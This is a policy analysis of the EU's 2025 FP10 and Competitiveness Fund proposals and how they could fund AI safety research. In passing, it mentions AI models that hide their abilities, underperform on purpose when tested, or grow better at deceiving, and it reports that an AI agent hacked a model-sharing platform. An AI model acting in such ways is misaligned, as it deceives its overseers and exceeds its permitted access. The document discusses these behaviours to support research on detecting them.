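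The Commission corrected the English version of the ECF proposal soon after publishing it. In the corrected text, COM(2025) 555 final/2, Article 3(2)(c) sets out the digital window's aims, which are to be pursued through Chapter VI and the funding tools in Chapter II. Since FP10 defines its digital research by reference to Chapter VI, amending that chapter could also change what that research covers.

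Article 3(2)(c) has four strands, and AI appears in two of them. The first is leadership in digital and AI technologies, including the transfer of technology and advanced infrastructure such as "AI-powered digital twins". The second is technological sovereignty, through resilient digital systems and strong cybersecurity. The third is spreading advanced digital services and infrastructure among citizens and businesses. The fourth is the digital transformation of companies and public authorities, through measures including the "rapid uptake of AI" and of digital identity wallets. None of the four mentions the safety of AI, but the list is open-ended, because the window's support "shall include, but not be limited to" these activities.

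The recitals explain what the Commission had in mind. They impose no duties, but officials are likely to draw on them when they write work programmes. The plans for AI in the recitals fall under four headings:

- Development. The Commission argues that the EU can become a global leader in AI if it makes better use of its researchers and companies. It blames chronic underinvestment in European technology for the present gap, and lists AI among the "critical frontier technologies" to invest in.
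- Computing. It wants European alternatives to the foreign suppliers of advanced semiconductors and AI chips, as well as investment in cloud services and in high-performance and quantum computing.
- Data and connections. Fast networks across borders would give users secure access to computing, cloud, data and AI capacities in other member states (recital 20). The Commission also refers to its Data Union Strategy.
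- Deployment. It wants companies and public authorities in every sector to take up digital technology, in order to raise productivity.

The main argument for all four is that depending on foreign technology makes the EU poorer and more vulnerable, so it should develop and use more of its own. Doing so could also help safety research, because researchers in Europe can study a model much more thoroughly if they have its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and enough computing power to run experiments on it. A European developer might give them both, and a public computing centre could supply the computing power. But more computing power and faster adoption do not make AI safer by themselves, and the same equipment can speed up the development of systems that nobody yet knows how to control.

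In Recital 28, the Commission also writes that it wants European technology to have "our shared values as the essential differentiator", and it sees open-source technology as one way to achieve this. It adds that EU policies should drive the support for digital leadership. The first policy it lists is the AI Act, the EU's law on the risks of AI systems. Most of the other AI policies it lists concern infrastructure and adoption, such as the Apply AI Strategy and the planned Cloud and AI Development Act.

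### The "next generation AI" moonshot

The Commission's most ambitious plan for AI is among eleven possible "moonshots", large projects with a strong scientific component. The Commission lists them in the explanatory memorandum of the FP10 proposal, the introduction that sets out its reasons. FP10, the ECF, national governments and private investors could fund these projects together, from research through to deployment. Besides AI, the list includes a quantum computer, a commercial fusion power plant, clean aircraft and a new particle collider at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva.

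The AI moonshot consists of "developing and applying the world's next generation AI". European scientists and companies would develop it for their own use, and it would attract the world's best researchers to Europe and keep them there. The Commission expects it to open opportunities "well beyond the current AI wave".

The Commission does not define the next generation of AI, which could mean larger language models, systems that learn in a different way, or AI that carries out scientific research. The AI moonshot also has no budget or deadline. The collider and fusion moonshots are more concrete, since the EU might pay up to 20% of the cost of the collider, and fusion power should reach the grid by 2034. The description of the AI moonshot does not mention safety either, although a project to build systems beyond the current generation would have obvious reasons to include it.

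The moonshot has very little legal weight because it appears in an explanatory memorandum, which accompanies a proposal but does not become part of the law. Parliament and the Council will not vote on the memorandum and cannot amend it. The passage also describes only "possible" projects that the two programmes "could" finance. If both regulations were adopted as proposed, the EU would not have to start the AI project, and the Commission could drop it without amending either one.

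Next-generation AI could still become important through the Competitiveness Coordination Tool, a proposed mechanism for agreeing on joint projects between the EU and its member states. The European Commission asks in recital 12 of the ECF proposal for work programmes that are consistent with the projects selected under this tool. If governments and the Commission chose next-generation AI as one of these projects, officials would have a strong reason to include it in the digital work programmes, and part of FP10's research money could go to it.

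The AI moonshot has no funds of its own and would probably share the €16.854 billion for digital research with the quantum computer. A large AI project could therefore leave less for smaller, independent studies. It could also bring new money into safety research, but the Commission would have to write testing and control into the work programme from the start.

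## Does safe or trustworthy AI keep a dedicated line in the Commission's text?

The Commission's text does not keep a dedicated line for safe or trustworthy AI. The three proposals of 16 July 2025 would repeal the current programmes' wording on trustworthy AI and put nothing equivalent in its place. AI safety research would remain eligible for funding because the legal description of digital research covers AI as a whole, but officials would decide in each work programme whether to fund any.

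The table applies the four tests of a dedicated line. Its last column names a subject that the Commission did protect in a similar way.

| Test | Safe or trustworthy AI | A subject with more protection |
|---|---|---|
| Name in the law | No: the fund's digital chapter lists AI, but not its safety | Cybersecurity, which has its own paragraph in that chapter |
| Reserved sum | No | Support for countries with weaker research systems: €5.387 billion of FP10 |
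| Own calls | Not required, though the Commission may open them | Social sciences and humanities, which must have "specific calls for proposals" |
| Condition on every AI project | Only general ethics rules | Human embryonic stem cells, with a specific rule on licences and controls |

The examples in the last column come from Article 39 of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on establishing the European Competitiveness Fund* (2025) and Articles 5, 6 and 22 of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation establishing Horizon Europe* (2025). The Commission was evidently willing, in some cases, to name subjects or reserve money in these proposals.

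### Where the key words appear

Only the articles of a law bind anyone, so the place of a word matters as much as the word itself. Much of the vocabulary of trustworthy AI does appear in the proposals, but almost always in connection with something else:

- "Trustworthy" does not appear in the articles or recitals of the FP10 regulation, in the specific programme, or in the ECF's digital chapter. The nearest phrase is "trust technologies", in Article 39(1) of the ECF proposal. It comes straight after digital identity and business wallets in a long list, so it probably means things like electronic signatures.
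- "Human-centric" is missing from the same texts. The Commission does promise "user-centric" procedures, in recital 17 of the ECF proposal and in the FP10 memorandum, but these are procedures for applying for money.
- "Safe" and "safety" occur in several articles of the ECF proposal. Article 33 covers "safe transport and mobility solutions", Article 37 health products that are "innovative, safe, accessible", and Article 3 the safety of activities in outer space.
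- "Robust" describes satellite services in recital 38 of the ECF proposal and "innovation ecosystems" in Article 17 of the FP10 regulation.
- "Ethical" appears in Article 22 of the FP10 regulation, under which every project must follow "ethical principles, including the highest standards of research integrity".
- "AI Act" appears in recital 28 and the memorandum of the ECF proposal, but not in the articles on digital leadership. In the FP10 memorandum, the Commission refers to the AI Continent Action Plan instead.

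Article 37 comes closest to a binding rule on safe AI. The health products it lists include "digital solutions" for cross-border health threats, so it could cover an AI tool that detects outbreaks. However, it concerns the safety of products intended for hospitals and health authorities, so a study of why AI systems fail would need a different legal basis.

The FP10 memorandum also mentions safety in its list of possible "moonshots", where the European Commission writes that automated transport "will improve transport safety". The passage does not discuss how to make the automated systems themselves safe.

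### What do "shared values" and the AI Act commit the Commission to?

A search for single words can miss a duty expressed in other terms. In the ECF proposal, European values and the enforcement of EU law might serve the same purpose as "trustworthy AI".

Recital 28 mentions both "shared values" and the AI Act, but commits nobody to anything. The European Commission does not list the values that should set European technology apart, or explain how an official could tell whether a product has them. The reference to the AI Act is just as loose, since the Act is one of about a dozen laws and strategies that are supposed to drive digital spending. Spending the whole budget on submarine cables and chip factories would still be in the spirit of the recital.

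Article 39 has more force because, under paragraph 2(a), the work on digital and AI leadership "shall include" developing basic digital technologies that "reflect Union values", protect the EU and help it compete globally. The treaties define the Union's values as human dignity, freedom, democracy, equality, the rule of law and human rights. A bias audit fits equality very well. The universities in Leuven, Turin and Tallinn could argue that their study of models that behave differently when tested serves Europe's security, since a public authority should not rely on a system that hides what it can do.

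The Commission would have to fund some technology of this kind, but it could choose which. A chip that encrypts personal data would reflect the right to privacy, improve security and perhaps sell well abroad. The Commission could fund such a chip and claim to have met the requirement without spending anything on AI.

Paragraph 2(e) of the same article is more promising. It covers support for the "development, implementation, monitoring and enforcement of relevant Union legislation and policy", including studies and tools. The AI Act clearly qualifies. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so the officials who enforce it need reliable ways to test them. They could use this paragraph to pay for evaluation methods. If FP10 paid for the research instead, Article 32 of the FP10 regulation would give EU institutions free access to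 the results for their own policy work.

This is probably the best legal argument for AI safety research in the three proposals. But the Commission put almost the same sentence into the chapters on clean industry and health, and even into the article on military transport, so it did not write it with AI in mind. The paragraph also favours work that helps to apply existing rules. A test for whether a model can help someone build a weapon would fit, but basic research on how a model represents its goals would be harder to justify, because no official could use it to enforce anything for years.

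### The missing thematic annex

The biggest change is in the specific programme. The current one has an annex that describes the research each part of Horizon Europe should fund and contains the passages on explainable and human-controlled AI. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Decision on establishing the Specific Programme implementing Horizon Europe* (2025) has 21 articles but no such annex, and it does not mention AI. Article 11(a) defines research under the Competitiveness component in one line, as the research activities of the policy windows "described in Chapters IV to VII" of the ECF regulation.

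The relevant chapter for digital research is Chapter VI, which has only two articles. Article 38 identifies the objectives and budget, and Article 39 describes the work. The first paragraph of Article 39 covers "the entire scope of the digital sector" and gives a long list of examples. AI comes first, but the only detail given is "including AI Factories and Gigafactories", which are computing centres. Paragraph 4 requires the digital work programmes to be coherent with the research activities under FP10. FP10's references to the fund therefore lead back to FP10, and the provisions along the way don't describe what AI research should achieve.

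The Commission did write such a description for FP10's Society component. Article 11(b) of the specific programme lists disinformation, hate speech, polarisation, inequality, demographic change, migration and mental health, among other subjects. The decision has no such list for the Competitiveness component, which would receive about nine times as much money as Society.

This change would help safety researchers in one respect. No official could tell the three universities that their study falls outside the programme, because "Artificial Intelligence" includes every kind of research on AI. They could even argue that support for digital technology is not "comprehensive", as Article 39(1) requires, if it ignores the ways AI can fail. But the argument is weak because the term is so broad that officials could answer, consistently with the article, that they had covered AI by funding faster training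 methods. The current annex mentions human control of AI, so an official who wants a call on that subject can at least cite the text.

Recital 23 of the FP10 regulation slightly helps the case for funding AI safety research. In it, the European Commission says the programme should support research on managing crises and disasters, and mentions "technological accidents" along with natural hazards, health emergencies and security threats. A serious AI failure would be a technological accident in the ordinary sense. But the recital is mainly about preparing for and responding to disasters, while most AI safety researchers want to prevent them. The recital also does not bind the Commission.

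### General ethics rules instead of AI-specific ones

Article 22 of the FP10 proposal replaces the current ethics article of Horizon Europe. It has two levels. All projects must comply with the law, including the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and with ethical principles. Further duties apply only to "award procedures identified in the work programme". In those procedures, applicants must:

- assess the ethics of their project's aim, methods and likely impact;
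- confirm that they will follow two codes of conduct, one on research integrity and one on fair research partnerships;
- confirm that any work they do outside the EU would also have been allowed in a member state;
- give details of licences and controls if they use human embryonic stem cells;
- obtain the necessary approvals, for example from an ethics committee or a data protection authority, before the relevant work starts.

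The assessment of likely impact could be useful for AI. For example, a team developing a new training method might have to consider whether it would also make models better at deceiving people. But applicants would make this assessment themselves, and only if the Commission chose to apply the rule to their call, whereas the current rule covers everyone. Article 22 also lacks the current screening procedure and the duty to reject unethical projects. The Commission apparently still expects to carry out ethics assessments, since Article 26 allows extra time for them before a grant is signed.

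The loss is greater on the deployment side, where the Digital Europe Programme's binding ethical requirements for AI would disappear with the programme. Neither the fund's general provisions in Chapter I nor its digital chapter replaces them. Article 9 excludes activities that are illegal under EU law, international law or the law of every member state, and activities that are already fully funded from elsewhere.

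The exclusion of illegal activities gives the AI Act some effect on the fund. The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as certain forms of social scoring, so the fund could not pay a city to introduce them. Article 21 of FP10 has a similar exclusion, but it would matter less because the AI Act largely exempts systems built purely for science.

The case for dropping the AI-specific duty is fairly convincing for a company selling recruitment software, but weaker for AI safety research. When lawmakers adopted Digital Europe in 2021, the EU had no general law on AI, and grant conditions were one of the few ways to influence how people built it. The AI Act now applies to risky products whether or not their makers receive public money, so a second set of rules for grant holders could add paperwork but little protection. However, the Act requires developers to control risks without funding research into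 how to do so.

### Why does the Commission want less detail?

The Commission gives separate reasons for flexible laws and for shorter work programmes. Its main argument for flexible laws is that priorities change during a seven-year budget. The Commission writes in the FP10 memorandum that the EU must be able to "respond to emerging or unforeseen priorities". In recital 50 of the ECF proposal, it describes work programmes as "the appropriate place to allocate budget in accordance with evolving policy priorities".

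AI is a good example of what the Commission has in mind. The 2021 annex mentions explainable AI and unsupervised learning, but it was written too early to anticipate that researchers would soon want to test chatbots for dangerous knowledge. A list from July 2025 would probably look just as dated by 2034. It could even do harm if officials kept funding its methods after researchers had moved on to better ones.

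The Commission wants to make the work programmes easier for applicants to use, with fewer topics and shorter descriptions. It also plans to minimise "single-project topics", which are calls so narrow that only one consortium can win. A well-connected group may lobby for such a topic to match its own plans, and everyone else who applies wastes months of work. An open topic gives the best idea a chance even if no official has thought of it.

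The Commission also asks lawmakers to show restraint, writing in the FP10 memorandum that the commitment of Parliament and the Council to simplification "will be key". If lawmakers added a sentence for every group with a good cause, the new laws would soon be as long as the old ones.

The objection is that a subject with no place in the law depends on each new work programme. Its supporters must win the same argument each time, often with different officials and under different political leadership. This is difficult for research teams, because a doctoral student needs three or four years of funding, and a laboratory that loses its grant may lose its staff to industry within months. The Commission could adopt multiannual work programmes, but in recital 50 it recommends them mainly for guarantees and financial instruments, so that banks and other financial partners can plan ahead.

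Projects already under way would also be less secure. Under Article 21(10) of the FP10 proposal, the Commission must be able to end a grant if the project "has lost its policy relevance". This makes sense when new technology has overtaken a project, but relevance is partly a political judgement, and a project is easier to defend if the law names its subject.

Today, a subject missing from the law can still appear in a detailed call, or the reverse. With a short law and broad topics, AI safety might not appear in either. Researchers could still apply, but evaluators who judge a proposal by its impact would have no text that lists safety among the results the EU wants. This would affect small fields most, since a narrow call for one or two projects is often all they can hope for.

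The ECF proposal has more than twenty articles on space policy, compared with two on digital technology. The space articles go into detail on satellite navigation, solar storms and asteroids, and Article 62 covers research on tracking objects in orbit so that operators can avoid collisions. The Commission explains in recital 38 that space services are sensitive and must keep running even in the most serious crises. The EU also owns satellites, which need rules on ownership and access, so some of the extra length is unavoidable. Still, the Commission wrote accident prevention into the proposal for space but not for AI.

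### What could a 2028 work programme fund, and what could it drop?

If the Commission's texts became law unchanged, the officials drafting the first digital work programme would be legally free to fund AI safety research. As part of the "entire scope of the digital sector", they could open one call only for research on evaluating general-purpose models and another on interpretability or alignment, each with its own budget within the research part of the programme. They could also fund testing tools that help to enforce the AI Act.

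Commission officials could bring back a safety condition for all AI projects without a vote in Parliament. Article 21(11) of the FP10 regulation lets the Commission add eligibility criteria for specific actions, including to reflect "specific policy requirements", and Article 9(5) of the ECF regulation is similar. The officials could require every team that trains a large model to test it for dangerous capabilities and report the results. Under Article 25 of the FP10 regulation, they could also tell evaluators, again without a vote, to consider technical robustness when scoring a proposal's excellence or impact.

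If other officials took over in 2029 and wanted all the digital research money to go towards catching up with American and Chinese developers, they could close both safety calls to new applicants, remove the testing requirement and delete the question about robustness from the application form. They could replace everything with one open topic on "next-generation AI". None of this would break any of the three laws, as long as they followed the normal procedure and consulted the member states.

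The officials would have less freedom with some other subjects. Under Article 39(3) of the ECF regulation, the digital activities "shall support" cybersecurity, so a programme that left it out would be open to a legal challenge. Article 29 requires each window to run special actions for smaller companies. Under Article 15 of the FP10 regulation, collaborative research must include early-stage work as well as projects close to the market, which would at least protect some basic research on AI. The officials would also have to respect the general ethics rules and fund some technology that reflects the Union's values.

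The three universities could apply in both years. In 2028 they would compete with other safety researchers, and the Commission would probably have chosen evaluators who know the field. In 2029 they would compete with teams promising faster and cheaper models, and would have to persuade a less specialised panel that it matters whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test.

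## Which other parts of the proposals could pay for AI safety research?

AI safety researchers could seek money from several parts of FP10 besides the digital calls, and the European Competitiveness Fund (ECF) could pay for work that helps to enforce the AI Act. The Commission's proposals of July 2025 reserve no money for AI safety in any of these areas. The European Research Council (ERC) is probably the best option, because applicants choose their own subject and don't need officials to make AI safety a priority first.

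The rules below come from the July 2025 texts, which the Council and Parliament may still change.

### Grants for researchers who choose their own subject

Researchers of any nationality, working in any field, could apply to the ERC. In Article 12 of the FP10 proposal, the European Commission emphasises people early in their careers. Excellence is the only criterion, so applicants would not have to show that their project helps European industry. A researcher in Leuven could apply to study models that detect when they are being tested, even if no work programme mentioned AI safety.

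Article 7 of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision establishing the Specific Programme implementing Horizon Europe* (2025) would give the ERC's Scientific Council "full authority over decisions on the type of research to be funded". This would protect safety research from officials who would rather spend the money on something else, but it would also prevent the Commission from asking the ERC to fund more of it. Whether safety projects won grants would depend largely on the reviewers, some of whom may find the risks of advanced AI too speculative. Reviewers may also see little frontier science in routine work, such as running the same safety tests on every new model.

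The Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions would pay for doctoral networks, postdoctoral fellowships and staff exchanges, again judging proposals on excellence alone. They would be open to any scientific field, but the Commission could target particular themes if the EU needed certain skills. A shortage of people who can evaluate AI models might qualify. For example, universities in Leuven, Turin and Tallinn could use a doctoral network to train a dozen students in interpretability, though they would need other funding for most of their senior staff and computing.

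Together, the ERC and the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions would have about €41.5 billion, roughly two and a half times the budget for collaborative digital research. The Commission did not divide this sum between them, and the money would have to cover every field of research.

### Money for new technology

The European Innovation Council (EIC) and support for innovation networks would share a budget of €38.8 billion. The EIC's Pathfinder grants would fund high-risk research up to the prototype stage, and its Transition grants would help researchers turn results into products. Its Accelerator would offer individual companies investment, with or without a grant. The EIC could also encourage public authorities to become the first customers for a new technology, such as software that checks whether an AI model is hiding its abilities.

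Most of the EIC's calls would be open to any subject. The EIC could also run "Challenges", in which a programme manager selects several projects that complement each other and supervises them as a group. This would suit research on AI evaluation because a manager could, for example, fund five methods for detecting hidden abilities and have all the teams try them on the same models.

The European Commission also wants to fund high-risk projects in stages and stop the ones that disappoint, according to its memorandum to the FP10 proposal. It borrowed this approach from the American ARPA research agencies, which have powerful programme managers. The articles of the regulation do not set out such stages for ordinary grants. Under Article 34, only companies that receive a grant combined with investment would have to meet milestones or risk losing their support.

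The EIC is a less natural source of money for research that doesn't lead to a product. A company that audits AI models for banks could fit well. A study showing that a popular training method makes models less honest would be a harder fit because nobody would buy it, though it might be more useful to the public. The Commission would also coordinate the Challenges with the ECF, so an AI Challenge could easily focus on faster or cheaper models.

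### Research on society and policy

Researchers could use part of the €7.6 billion for FP10's Society component to measure how well chatbots persuade voters, or how automated decisions affect fundamental rights. The component also covers innovation that "facilitates societal acceptance of technologies". A call on this subject could fund research into what would make AI systems worthy of public trust, or merely into how to overcome people's resistance to them. Alignment and interpretability research would rarely fit any of these subjects.

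Governments that care about AI safety would have more influence over the Society component, the EIC and the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions than over digital research, because their officials could block the Commission's draft work programmes for those three parts.

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, would receive €2.6 billion for its non-nuclear work, or around €370 million a year across all policy areas. Its own staff would do the research, so outside teams could not apply for this money, but they could sign a collaboration agreement with the centre or invite it into a consortium. The centre's tasks would include technical support for EU policy, so its scientists could develop tests for the AI Act, although the Commission did not specifically name that task.

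The university in Tallinn could also lead a network on AI evaluation, with Leuven and Turin as partners. The money would come from the part of FP10 reserved for countries with weaker research systems, where only organisations from those countries could lead projects. Estonia is on the list for networking projects.

### Would the ECF pay for AI Act enforcement and testing?

The Commission could use the ECF to help enforce the AI Act, evaluate models and build testing facilities, but the proposal does not guarantee money for any of them.

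The need for such support became clearer in 2026. The EU's rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). From that day, the Commission could demand access to frontier models. Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Days earlier, an OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. By October, the Commission faced criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026).

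The legal basis for such support would be Article 39(2)(e) of the ECF proposal, which covers enforcing EU law. There, the European Commission lists studies, tools, support for "the relevant institutions" and cooperation between national authorities. The Commission could pay for testing software for all 27 member states to share. It could also bring national AI safety organisations together. Uuk reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, has called for this.

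It is less clear whether the ECF could pay for more evaluators at the Commission. Article 4 allows spending on staff who manage the fund, but enforcing the AI Act is a different job. The phrase "supporting the relevant institutions" might be broad enough to include the evaluators' salaries. If not, the Commission could still contract outside experts to carry out evaluations.

Article 39(2)(c), in the digital chapter, lists testing and experimentation facilities as examples of infrastructure, alongside supercomputers and submarine cables. The Commission does not specify what the facilities should test, so it could keep funding the kind that Digital Europe supports, or build a secure laboratory for testing frontier models.

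FP10 could also help fund such a laboratory. It would pay up to 20% of the building costs of new world-class research and technology infrastructures, which include places to test and validate technology. The rules allow several EU programmes to fund the same project, so the ECF could cover part of the rest.

### Who could apply, and on what terms?

FP10 would normally require three organisations from three countries to apply together, though the Commission could waive this in a work programme. Even without a waiver, a single organisation could apply to the ERC, the EIC or the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions, or for a "coordination and support action", which pays for things like workshops and networks but usually not for research. The ECF's general rules set no minimum number of partners, though an individual call might.

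The Commission would normally pay lump sums. Applicants would agree a fixed price for the work in advance and would not have to account for every hour and receipt. This would save a small team a lot of paperwork but expose it to more risk, because the grant would not automatically increase if, for example, the price of computing doubled halfway through the project.

Non-profits and small firms could get the same full funding as universities under FP10, though the Commission could set a lower rate for a particular call. The Commission would also pay 25% on top of most direct costs to cover overheads such as rent and administration. The general rules in the ECF proposal do not guarantee full funding, so a non-profit might need another source of money for part of an enforcement project.

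The European Commission could exceed the seven-month limit for signing grant agreements for ERC grants and for projects that need an ethics or security review. Research on dangerous capabilities may well need both kinds of review, since the researchers have to find out whether a model can do something harmful.

The Commission could use a faster procedure from the ECF for urgent work and decide within 60 days of the deadline. It would check the applicant's documents after signing the agreement and pay no advance until the checks were finished. A university could probably wait for the money, but a small non-profit might struggle to pay its staff in the meantime.

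The EU preference rules that FP10 would adopt from the ECF could cause problems for teams that test foreign models. For example, an American developer might give a European team access to an unreleased model only if the developer can veto publication. If the call required participants to keep full control of their results, the team might have to give up either the grant or access to the model. For calls that affect security or public order, the European Commission could also restrict who owns or manages the participating organisations, or require security clearances.

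FP10 would also be open to dual-use research, which has both civilian and military applications. One example is testing whether an AI model can break into a computer network, which both companies and armies need to know. Dual-use funding could therefore be another source of money for safety researchers, especially through the EIC, which could support defence technology. But companies and other organisations that took the EIC's defence money would face stricter rules on foreign control.

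Secrecy is a related difficulty. Grant holders would have to publish their results as soon as feasible, with an exception for security concerns. A team testing AI models' knowledge of biological weapons could publish its general method and keep the most dangerous questions confidential, but other researchers would find it harder to check the work.

### Example: a five-person non-profit

A non-profit with five staff in Vienna might want €1.5 million for a three-year project on how to evaluate dangerous capabilities. All the figures are illustrative. Salaries would cost €975,000, at €65,000 per person per year, and computing and travel would cost €225,000. That makes €1.2 million in direct costs, and the 25% for overheads adds €300,000. With a funding rate of 100%, the grant would cover the full €1.5 million.

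| Route | Could it apply alone? | What would evaluators judge? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERC grant | Yes, with a lead researcher | Excellence only | The project must be outstanding science |
| Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowship | Yes | Excellence only | It supports a researcher's career, not a whole team |
| EIC Pathfinder grant | Yes | Excellence, impact and implementation | The project should lead to new technology |
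| Society or digital research call | No, unless the Commission waives the rule | Excellence, impact and implementation | It needs two foreign partners and a suitable topic |
| ECF enforcement call or contract | Probably | Criteria set for each call or contract | The Commission defines the task |
| Joint Research Centre | No grants available | Not applicable | It can only offer collaboration |

For an ERC grant, the non-profit would need a scientific question that matters beyond the latest models. One example could be how to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A model may fail a test because it cannot do the task, because the tester gave poor instructions, or because it is deliberately underperforming. A method for telling these cases apart would be a scientific advance. The lead researcher would have to convince the reviewers that the idea is excellent, but not that anyone will use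 it soon. The proposals do not set a maximum grant, so the ERC's work programme would determine whether €1.5 million is too much.

An EIC Pathfinder application would focus more on the tool the research would produce. The non-profit might propose a prototype that automatically tries many ways to bring out a model's capabilities. If the prototype worked, the non-profit could later apply for a Transition grant to develop it further. The Accelerator would be a realistic option only if the staff founded a company.

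The non-profit could join the universities in Leuven, Turin and Tallinn in applying to a digital research call. The four partners might ask for €4 million and give €1.5 million to the non-profit. Evaluators would judge the whole project. Under the impact criterion, they might ask whether the officials who enforce the AI Act could use the tests. Under the implementation criterion, they would probably check whether the team has access to suitable models, enough computing power and a safe place to keep sensitive material. A Society call would be a poor fit unless the study focused on something like political manipulation.

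An ECF contract might be the quickest way to put the non-profit's skills to use, but the Commission would decide what to test. The staff could spend three years checking models for regulators and have little time left to improve the methods.

If the non-profit applied alone for an FP10 grant, it would also have to pass a financial check, because it is asking for at least €1 million. If its finances were weak, the European Commission could ask an affiliated organisation to share liability for the grant, but a five-person non-profit may not have an affiliate. The Commission could not demand a bank guarantee, because a common insurance fund would cover the risk of a grant holder failing to repay what it owes. The non-profit could avoid the automatic check by asking for €950,000, but it would then have to cut the project by more than a third.

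A good proposal might fail because the call ran out of money. In some calls, the Commission could then award it a Competitiveness Seal, a quality label that makes it easier to find funding elsewhere. Austria could fund the project but would not have to.

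## What did researchers, industry and AI safety advocates ask for?

Most organisations that lobbied on FP10 and the European Competitiveness Fund (ECF) wanted a bigger budget, simpler rules or more say over the work programmes. Very few raised AI safety. The clearest exception is *AI Preparedness*, a list of twenty policy options from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. One option is a large increase in public funding for the basic science of safe AI, but the think tank doesn't name a sum or ask for a reserved share of either programme.

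### The public consultation of 2025

Respondents to the Commission's consultation gave their views on EU funding for competitiveness in general. The consultation closed ten weeks before the proposals came out, so respondents could not object to the omission of passages on trustworthy AI.

The results are also a poor guide to how many people cared about AI safety. Most of the questions were closed. For the open answers and the 462 position papers, the European Commission relied on an outside study that used a large language model to sort the material by topic. The study checked the results against a hand-coded sample and then against a second model. Its list of topics started from the Commission's own suggestions and was adjusted after a trial run, but a worry that only a few respondents shared could easily have ended up under a broader heading.

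The Commission warns that the 2,034 survey responses are not a representative sample of the EU population. People chose whether to take part, and some did so through organised campaigns. Even an exact count of the papers on AI safety would mostly measure how well its supporters had mobilised.

### Universities and research funders

Seven associations of universities and research institutes (CESAER, the Coimbra Group, EUA, EU-LIFE, The Guild, LERU and YERUN) jointly proposed line-by-line changes to the Commission's FP10 text in *Proposed joint amendments to the FP10 legal texts* (CESAER, 1 December 2025). The Commission wanted FP10 to be "tightly connected" with the ECF, but the associations preferred "coherence and complementarity" because they feared that research would become subordinate to the fund. They also wanted FP10 to concentrate on the early steps of research, "with excellence as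 the sole criterion", and to give researchers at the frontier of knowledge more predictable funding.

The associations' proposed changes to the opening recitals don't mention AI, but some would help AI safety researchers. The universities in Leuven, Turin and Tallinn have no product to offer, so their study of AI models that detect when they are being tested would do better in a programme that favours early-stage work. But the associations also wanted to keep defence research out of FP10, including the European Innovation Council's planned support for defence start-ups. A team that tests whether AI models can break into computer networks might then lose a possible source of funding.

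In March 2026, CESAER (2026), which represents universities of science and technology, proposed its own amendments to the specific programme. It wanted the Commission to stop planning FP10 research inside the ECF's policy windows, and member states to keep as much power over the work programmes as they have today. Research officials would then probably plan collaborative AI research again. They may be more open to studies with no immediate industrial use, though they could still leave safety out.

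CESAER also asked for deadlines to be spread out more evenly, after unusually many calls closed in September 2025. In its amendments to the FP10 regulation, CESAER (2026) suggested checking compliance with European research policies once per organisation, where possible, instead of once per project. Small changes like these matter to a non-profit with five staff, who cannot write three applications in the same month.

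Other research bodies had similar worries about the fund. Aurora (2025), a network of universities, warned five days before the proposals came out that early collaborative research might move to the ECF and have to follow its priorities. Science Europe (2025), which represents national research funders and research organisations, accepted that FP10 should align closely with the ECF but insisted on room for fundamental research and for projects that researchers propose themselves. The following February, Science Europe (2026) published amendments that build on a broader idea of "competitiveness" it had been developing since 2025. This broader idea could help safety research if officials accept that unreliable technology is bad for business.

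The associations then appealed to the member states in a joint statement from late May, just before ministers met, YERUN's *Universities and research institutes call on Council to build on Parliament’s momentum* (2026). In September the seven associations demanded at least €200 billion for FP10, the amount Parliament was asking for. EU-LIFE's *Universities and research institutes call for at least €200 billion* (2026) adds that the budget should be stable and protected.

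EUA's *Investing In What Makes Europe Strong* (2026) reports on the event where they presented this demand. Its key takeaways cover budgets, talent and academic freedom, and mention digital technologies but not AI. Two points from the event are still relevant to a reserved budget for AI safety. Participants argued that new priorities should come with additional money, so the associations would probably oppose a safety budget taken from existing research funds. Maria Leptin, the president of the ERC, said that nobody can predict which discoveries will prove groundbreaking, which is a reason for a broad programme rather than separate budgets for particular themes.

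Stephanie Wehner, who leads a European alliance on the quantum internet, described how a new field can start without a reserved budget. ERC grants paid for the scientific foundations, and collaborative funding later brought the groups together. AI safety could develop the same way, but only if officials opened a suitable collaborative call once the ERC projects had produced results.

### Industry

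DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for the digital industry, published the most detailed industry paper on how the two programmes should treat AI, *Amendments to the Competitiveness Fund and Horizon Europe*, on 10 February 2026. The association wanted at least a quarter of the whole EU budget to go to developing and deploying critical technologies. With a budget of nearly €2 trillion, that would be around €500 billion, almost ten times the ECF's digital window. The money would come from all four windows and cover AI, chips, quantum technology and seven other fields.

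DIGITALEUROPE proposed raising Competitiveness and Society's share of FP10 from 43% to 55%, or €96.3 billion. It pointed out that the same kind of research gets 56% of the current programme. The table shows what this proposal and the universities' demand could mean for collaborative digital research if every theme grew at the same rate.

| Proposal | FP10 total | Collaborative digital research |
|---|---|---|
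| Commission, July 2025 | €175 billion | €16.9 billion |
| EU-LIFE and its partners, September 2026 | At least €200 billion | About €19.3 billion |
| DIGITALEUROPE, February 2026 | €175 billion | About €21.4 billion |

DIGITALEUROPE's plan would benefit digital research most, but it might not benefit AI safety researchers. With the total budget unchanged, the rest of FP10 would lose about €20 billion. If the Commission spread that cut evenly, the ERC and the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions, which let researchers choose their own topics, would lose about €8.5 billion between them.

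DIGITALEUROPE also wanted to replace the long list of technologies, beginning with AI, in Article 39 of the ECF proposal with a reference to "critical technologies crucial for European competitiveness and security". A board of stakeholders would help to set priorities. AI would remain eligible because it is on the EU's 2023 list of critical technologies. But safety researchers could no longer point out that the Commission's text also covers "the entire scope of the digital sector", and would have to show that their work serves competitiveness or security. Security would be the easier case to make for a study of models that hide their capabilities.

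DIGITALEUROPE asked for strong representation of technology leaders, growing companies and industry associations on the board. It did not ask for seats for independent researchers, which could be a problem for them.

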